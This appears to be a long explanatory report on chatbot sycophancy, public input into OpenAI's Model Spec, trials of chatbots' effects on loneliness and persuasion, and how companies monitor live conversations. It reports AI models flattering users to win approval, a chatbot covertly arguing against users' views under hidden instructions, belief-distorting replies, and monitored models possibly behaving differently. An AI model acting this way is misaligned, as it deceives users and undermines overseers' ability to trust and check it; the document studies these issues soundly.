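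These results don't contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and their preference training used prepared comparisons rather than live ratings from a mass public. Yang and colleagues also point out that human preferences could have entered at the earlier stage, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. But the study suggests that a developer who threw away the thumbs data would still have a sycophantic model.

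It also matters whose preferences a developer collects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. When the user had made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, public voters on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The prompts and instructions also differed, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole gap.

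Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce an effect, so a typical value would probably add less than three points. Training for warmth had a similar effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), raising the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

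### Writing the default down

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave by default. Under the February 2025 version, models should act "like a firm sounding board" and not like a sponge that hands out praise, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. Two months later, GPT-4o flattered users despite this rule. Because the rule was public, outsiders could see that the flattery was a fault and not OpenAI's policy.

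OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the guidance by who can override it. Users and developers can change defaults but not hard rules, such as the refusal to help make a bomb. The model may infer a user's preferred tone from context, but it should drop its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if explicitly asked. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also commits not to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

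On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired most of its detailed rules on style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on users' preferences. A new section covers the use of memories and past conversations. The new text criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it but should leave the decision to them.

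Broad values can cover situations that no rule anticipated, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether an answer complies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the five values good but notes that they often conflict. The post also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The person with the restaurant plan is a hard case because encouragement could count as care or as a failure of honesty, depending on how much the person already knows about the risk.

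OpenAI measures compliance by having GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and a model's answer, then score the answer from 1 to 7. It repeats this five times and takes the median, which reduces random errors but not any consistent bias in the grader. OpenAI says that its live models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Asking the public

Writing down a default doesn't settle who should choose it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

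The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, GPT-5 Thinking was trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the text of the Spec. The participants also never saw the changes OpenAI derived from their answers.

A random sample of 1,000 people measures an evenly split opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or a billion. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. A group that makes up 1% of users, which is 12 million people on ChatGPT, would have about ten members in the sample, and the margin of error for them would be around 30 points. OpenAI could deliberately recruit more people from such groups. Its own sample was not random, since everyone had to read English and about a third lived in the United States.

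People who never use ChatGPT are harder to include. Participants ranked the answers by their own preferences, without weighing wider effects on society. But when someone asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel, the answer also affects the other person. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models (2026)* cites a test in which 11 models took whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented in 48% of cases. Both people in a quarrel could therefore ask the same chatbot, each believe they were right, and each give it a thumbs-up.

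OpenAI adopted some of the changes its survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that no participant could judge from a single prompt, such as mass political manipulation. That is a sensible reason not to follow a survey blindly, but it also means the company makes the final decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its October 2026 Spec. An open invitation mostly attracts people who already follow the subject, so it is a worse measure of public opinion than the survey.

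### Personalisation and regional versions

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. Personalisation could solve the calorie problem without a vote, because a chatbot that remembers a user's eating disorder can leave out calorie counts for that person and include them for everyone else.

The same memory can also reveal what the user wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users sought agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

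The increase shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Real memories are often sparser and messier than these profiles, so the result doesn't show how often personalisation misleads actual users. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2, and its successors may do better. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

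Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for correction, but a profile can hold facts that a correct answer needs. If a user with high blood pressure believes in herbal remedies and asks about stopping their tablets, the chatbot should consider the blood pressure without deferring to the belief. Both may appear in the same paragraph of the profile. The Spec's distinction between tone and truthfulness is the right one here, though the 14-model test suggests that many models have trouble following it.

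Regional defaults are a cruder form of personalisation, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults for different value systems. If 70% of people in one country prefer blunt answers and 30% do in another country of the same size, one global default suits half of all users, while two national defaults suit 70%. The remaining 30% in each country still get the wrong default, and they may find it harder to object to because it is presented as their own culture.

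Each version also needs its own safety evidence, as different software versions in a robotaxi fleet would. Regional differences in tone are fairly harmless, but if versions differed on facts, people on either side of a border would get different accounts of the same war.

### Does scale change the problem in kind?

On one view, aligning a chatbot with the public has more in common with governing than with customer service. A public of a billion people can't negotiate, make exceptions for each other or see the results the way staff in an insurance office can, so the developer has to substitute statistics for consent. The model may also change the opinions of the people whose ratings train its successor.

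The reply is that these problems predate chatbots. Broadcasters, schools and legislatures have long chosen one rule for millions of people who disagree, and flattery is much older than computers. If chatbots only make these problems bigger, familiar remedies should work, such as representative samples, protection for minorities and a right of appeal.

The evidence suggests that sycophancy doesn't depend on how many people use a model. Shapira and colleagues' theorem does not include the number of users, and the models that Yang and colleagues studied were sycophantic before any preference training. An office that trained a chatbot on its own staff's ratings could also make it sycophantic.

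In practice, though, the office would take too long to collect enough ratings. Meta trained its reward model on about 100,000 messages with hearts. If the office's staff generated 2,000 drafts a day and put a heart on one in 1,000, they would need 137 years to collect that many. At the same rate, ChatGPT's users would give that many in under an hour. Scale doesn't create the incentive to flatter, but it makes it practical to train on user ratings, which is a powerful way to make a model flatter people.

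An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would train copies of one model on equal numbers of ratings from 100, 10,000 and a million people, then measure how often each copy endorsed false claims and how well it served the least satisfied 5% of users. They would repeat this with groups of equal size but different levels of internal disagreement. If only the amount of disagreement matters, small and large groups that disagree equally should produce similar results. Worse results from the larger groups would be evidence against that view.

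Finding out whether a model changes how its users rate answers needs a longer test. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* reports how flattering models affect their users, but not whether those users then rate answers differently. A developer could keep some regions on an older model for a year and ask people in every region to rate the same set of answers before and after. Suppose that wherever people used the new model, their ratings shifted towards answers typical of it, and that a successor trained on those ratings went further in the same direction. A larger survey would then not reveal what the public wants independently of the model. An office can compare its chatbot's users with people who have never used it, but this becomes harder for a developer as nearly everyone comes to use its model.

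## Measuring how chatbots and feeds change the people who use them

If a chatbot made each of its users lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, hardly anyone would notice. In a random pairing of a user with an otherwise similar non-user, the user would be the lonelier one about 53% of the time. Someone reading the conversations might find nothing wrong either, because the harm could come from hundreds of ordinary questions about recipes and tax forms that the user would once have asked a friend.

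A large survey could detect a difference between people who use chatbots and people who don't, but it couldn't show whether the chatbots caused it, because the two groups also differ in other ways. People who never use ChatGPT are also an imperfect comparison group, because they have friends, teachers and colleagues who do.

### Why a link with loneliness doesn't show the cause

An observational study records what people do without changing it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes one, a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both the loneliness and the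 AI use.

The link between companion use and loneliness proves little about the effect of companions, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 20% of young people are lonely, and half of them use an AI companion, compared with about 29% of everyone else. That gives 33% overall, as in the survey. Even if companions have no effect on anyone, 30% of users are lonely, compared with 15% of non-users. Now suppose companions help, and a fifth of the lonely users stop being lonely. Then 24% of users are still lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, so a survey taken at one moment would make a helpful product look harmful.

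Gallup's data also suggest what the "something else" might be. Young people with no trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to lack every kind of friendship the survey covered. A teenager in that position might be lonely and talk to a chatbot without either causing the other.

Following the same people over time helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people over 12 months, in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship and people who increased their use tended to feel worse afterwards. The link may therefore run in both directions. The researchers tracked major events such as breakups and house moves, but someone slowly drifting away from friends could use a chatbot more and become lonelier without any such event.

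### Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each person gets, so the groups differ on average only in their treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial conducted jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

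Heavy users in this trial ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. People cite this finding most often, but it is observational even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long they talked. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to 28. The finding has the same weakness as the Gallup survey, although Fang and colleagues did adjust for how lonely people were at the start. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so the change could have come from the season.

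Voice users were slightly less lonely at the end than text users who had spent the same amount of time using the chatbot. However, the expressive voice itself increased use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares an average user of the expressive voice with an unusually keen text user, which brings back the kind of difference that randomisation had removed.

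In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) created the missing comparison group by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

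Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Its members also met more people in person and felt better supported, and their working hours were not noticeably different. The result is surprising because 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to a chatbot.

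The evidence is fairly thin. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had agreed to give up AI may have reported feeling more sociable because they expected to. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a day without AI partly to reduce this problem. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16, but only 442 people answered that survey. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people most attached to it.

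### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Persuasion is easier to test than loneliness, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this with British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

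| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for three weeks and could win up to £1,000. Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed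 standard campaign advertisements.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for its chance. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

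- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- **Open persuasion.** People used the normal chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which it argued against their view.
- **Control.** People used the normal chatbot throughout and had a final chat about autumn.

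The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% range for the covert campaign's shift on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect there.

One reason is that chances to persuade were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw the message. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect, though. Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard the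 argument because of their assignment, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had heard their last hint days or weeks earlier. Among those whose last opening came within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on people who heard the argument was 0.14, although these people may differ from the rest. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations shrank to 0.10 after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at a similar rate, the gap would narrow but remain large.

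A company that wanted more influence could argue harder or raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even these restrained hints made people slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could also train persuasion into the model instead of relying on instructions. It would have years instead of eight weeks, though the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. The experiment also provides little evidence about people who bring up politics themselves, which would give a covert chatbot the opening it lacked here.

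### Switching X's ranking on and off

A social media feed has more chances to influence people than a chatbot, because it chooses what they see every time they open it. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run a trial without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

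The effect depended on which feed people had been using. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

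Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them. Those accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm doesn't return people to where they began. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because the first had chosen to leave X's default setting.

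In an earlier study, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. The X trial suggests that removing an influence can be a poor test of whether it ever had an effect, so the Meta result is weaker evidence than it seemed that ranking doesn't matter politically. Trials that take chatbots away have the same problem. If someone has already lost a few friends through years of use, two weeks without ChatGPT won't bring them all back, and a trial would underestimate the harm.

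Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent experiment on X, published in 2025, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down the feed. This affected how people felt about the other party. The seven-week trial did not find an effect on party feeling, but the two results are compatible. The extension targeted one kind of post, whereas the choice of feed changes everything at once, and some of those changes may cancel out.

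### What Anthropic found in its conversation logs

Companies can study users' conversations with their chatbots, which most outsiders cannot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's own judgement: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's moral judgements, or taking over personal decisions and actions.

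To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic was rated a mild distortion of reality, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was rated severe. The models then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries. In one group, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, and returned for the next message 50 or 100 times.

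Of the three severe problems, potential to distort reality was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe problems, which fits the evidence that training on approval can encourage sycophancy.

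These rates depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate rating and a severe rating of the same conversation as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The screening step, in contrast, lowered the rates, because it discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems or warning signs.

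The word "potential" matters here because a transcript seldom shows whether the user came to believe what the chatbot told them. The researchers looked for signs that users had, such as regret over a message that "wasn't me" or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower limit because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

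As with OpenAI's counts of users in distress, researchers can't tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot. A person convinced that neighbours are spying on them may have held that belief for years. Researchers also can't use the logs to detect the kind of harm that Zhao and colleagues may have found. When someone asks Claude how to fix a tap instead of calling a relative, every reply can be accurate and considerate, and the classifier would correctly rate each such conversation as "none", however many there were.

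### When a small average matters

The covert campaign in the basic income trial moved the average answer by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. That could mean that 5% of people moved one point towards the chatbot's position, or that 10% did and 5% moved one point away. Multiplying 0.05 by 100 million users gives a total of five million scale points. This is not the number of people converted, because many small changes or a few large ones could produce the same total.

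In the debating experiment, AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100 on average, but 48% of people who had opposed a policy ended up supporting it. Human persuaders converted between 24% and 34% of opponents. Some opponents must have started just below the midpoint, where a small shift was enough to change their side. If opponents held firmer views, the same average shift could convert far fewer of them.

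The yes-or-no result is easier to scale up because it counts people. If the covert campaign's 1-point effect applied to ten million voters, it would add 100,000 supporters. That is a net figure, so it could mean 300,000 people won over and 200,000 put off. The 95% range for the net figure runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. The calculation also assumes that ordinary voters respond like people paid to have ten conversations a week with a chatbot, on an issue that the researchers chose because few people have firm views about it. It also leaves out rival campaigns, which would respond in an election.

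A small shift can still decide a close election. Moving 1% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two percentage points. Velez and colleagues point out that their covert effect was about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate, and campaigns evidently consider that worth paying for. But television advertisements are public, so opponents can reply to them.

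A small shift in the average can also have a large effect at the extremes. If loneliness follows a bell curve and scores more than two standard deviations above average count as severe, 2.3% of people are severely lonely. Making everyone 0.1 standard deviations lonelier would raise that to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. Among 1.2 billion users, that is roughly seven million more severely lonely people.

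That number depends entirely on the assumption that everybody shifts equally. The number of severely lonely people might not change if chatbots mostly replace small talk among people who have plenty of company, but it would be much higher if the whole effect fell on people who were already isolated. A trial with 625 participants would contain only about 14 people above that threshold, far too few to distinguish these cases. Applying the trial's average to all ChatGPT users would also treat people who ask one question a week like Americans who use it for at least 15 minutes a day.

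The same caution applies to benefits. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Researchers arranged those conversations too. If believers rarely ask a chatbot to challenge them, the benefit could shrink in ordinary use as much as the effect of covert persuasion did.

### Tests that only the companies can run

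By a standard calculation, a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, if each person answers once. Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, and 0.034 takes about 14,000. Velez and colleagues needed only 2,566 respondents in total because they had asked the same people for their views beforehand, which removes much of the variation between individuals.

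OpenAI could study many more people with a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of users who go without a change after everyone else has received it. Suppose it withheld a new memory feature from 1% of its users, or 12 million people, for a year. If only one in 100 of them answered a survey about their friendships, OpenAI would have 120,000 responses to compare with those of people who had the feature. Unlike a short A/B test before launch, this could detect harm that takes months to develop. The two groups of respondents would be comparable only if the feature did not affect who answered.

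Only a company can randomise a change to its own model across millions of accounts, keep the groups separate for a year and link survey answers to what people discussed. It can also do this without telling people which group they are in, so that they don't know what the researchers expect of them. It is harder to say whether the company should do this without asking them first, particularly if it suspects that one version is harmful.

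Outside researchers have made surprising progress with workarounds. They have used a setting that X already offered, rearranged X's feed with a browser extension, built their own chatbot and paid people to give up AI. Their independence also matters because OpenAI staff helped write the MIT study and Anthropic staff led the study of Anthropic's logs. Outsiders may also be better able to create a group that uses no AI. If OpenAI locked people out of ChatGPT, many would switch to Google's Gemini, but volunteers can agree to have every assistant blocked. However, these trials have lasted only weeks, with hundreds or thousands of paid volunteers. Without company data, the researchers can't tell how closely those volunteers resemble ordinary users.

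Neither kind of trial has measured what happens when a whole community changes its habits. Someone who gives up ChatGPT can ask friends instead, but those friends may have got used to not being asked. To measure this, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or schools, for example by having a company launch a feature in some towns a year before others. The trial would need many towns because people in the same town resemble each other. With a correlation of only 0.01 between them, 1,000 participants in one town provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, so detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take around 18 towns in each group. A company that can switch features on by location could run such a trial, provided it starts before every town has the feature.

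## Monitoring live conversations with chatbots

Trials like these measure effects that build up over months or years. But a company may have only days to respond to a user who is planning an attack, and the only warning may be in a conversation that none of its staff has read. Chatbot companies therefore check conversations automatically as they happen. This is one kind of post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and examining evidence about a system's behaviour and effects while it is in use.

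### From a message to a police referral

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT over several evenings that a former colleague ruined his life, then asks when that colleague's office closes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what could happen next. Automated tools, including classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), scan his messages. A classifier typically scores a conversation, and the company chooses the score above which a person will review it. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and looks for any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

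| Stage | Who sees the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Nobody, unless the score passes the threshold | Slang, sarcasm, risk spread over many messages |
| Random sampling | Researchers or contractors | Almost anything rare |
| Human review | A small trained team | Whatever the user does outside the chat |
| Action on the reply or account | The user, who gets a refusal, a helpline number or a ban | A new account, or another company's chatbot |
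| Referral | The police | People whose plans sound vague |
| Feedback into training | The developers | Cases that no earlier stage found |

No single message in the example is alarming, so software that scores messages one at a time would probably let them all through. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually.

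The best public evidence on what classifiers miss comes from Anthropic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, had Claude rate how concerning a random sample of conversations were, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations requesting an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of role-plays with sensitive themes and no limits. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user wanted it translated. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

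Those classifiers are two years old. Tamkin and colleagues also treated Claude's ratings as correct, although Claude could make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers. A missed flag doesn't mean that anyone got harmful material, since Claude may have refused the request.

Reviewers' decisions can help improve the classifier, but only on the kinds of conversation that reach reviewers. If the classifier never flags translations, nobody will correct its mistakes on them. Reviewing a random sample of conversations avoids this problem, but the sample will seldom contain rare cases.

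Sampling also exposes ordinary users' conversations to strangers. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that outside workers read ChatGPT conversations to evaluate the company's models. OpenAI anonymises the conversations first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible.

### A reviewer's day

The threshold determines how many reviewers the company needs and how many innocent users it accuses. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user is planning to hurt someone. A reviewer spends six minutes on each alert and so handles 80 in an eight-hour day. Reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases they see and mistake 2% of the harmless ones for real. The table applies the alert-precision formula to three thresholds.

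| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Alert precision | Reviewers needed | Real cases referred to police | Innocent people referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 126 | 86 | 200 |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 14 | 72 | 20 |
| High | 50 | 100 | 33% | 2 | 45 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to low gets about 40 more dangerous people referred each day, along with 198 more innocent ones. With the low threshold, each reviewer reads 80 alerts a day and on average fewer than one is real, so dismissing alerts can easily become a habit. If boredom halved the share of real cases that reviewers recognised, the 126 reviewers would refer about 43 real cases a day, slightly fewer than the two reviewers refer with the high threshold.

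A company can set a different threshold for each kind of response. The threshold for showing a helpline number can be low, because showing it to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but a police visit calls for a high one. OpenAI grades its responses in roughly this way. ChatGPT offers crisis resources, and by November 2026 the company could also end chats that fixate on violence, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

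Those 200 referrals amount to just over two a day, or one for every 1.4 billion messages at a volume of three billion a day. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The number could be low because few users are dangerous, because the threshold is high or because the detectors miss most cases. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many conversations reviewers read, how many referrals the police found justified and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without triggering an alert.

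### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. **Group.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
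3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without personal details.
5. **Check.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Staff see only the titles, descriptions and totals. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues checked its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

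Dropping small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual harms. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations from 50 accounts, and the sample contains 250,000 conversations. A harm then has to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear, even if the software groups every case correctly. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a harm just below that rate would happen almost 20,000 times a day. A sample a thousand times larger would reveal much rarer harms, but no sample would be large enough to reveal one person's attempt to make a weapon. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

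For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections. Clio then keeps small groups of conversations and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In this mode, Clio found a network of automated accounts that were producing keywords to manipulate search engines. This abuse was easier to detect across many conversations, because none of them broke Anthropic's rules by itself and a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to act.

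In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and published the first results from outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could not block a finding for being embarrassing, although it chose the groups and could remove confidential information.

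The outside researchers couldn't read the conversations either, so mistakes were hard to catch. If a question asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The partners had tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of older conversations, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude.

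Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical conversations to show that layered protections like Clio's can still leak private information, and argues that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough. Anthropic acknowledges the risk but considers such an attack impractical on its live system. It plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. If the minimum in the example rose tenfold, a harm would have to occur in at least one conversation in 500 to appear in the results.

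### What NIST found missing

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, known as AI 800-4. For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the agency held three workshops in April and May 2025 with officials, companies and academics. The study gives the total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The result was six categories of monitoring:

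| Category | Question | One of the main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers to compare live output with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Records scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
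| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident reports that miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Some problems affect every category. Participants said they had no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Companies have little reason to report their own incidents, since reports can expose them to lawsuits and help competitors. Human review is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as the number of users grows. Participants also worried that monitoring could itself violate users' privacy.

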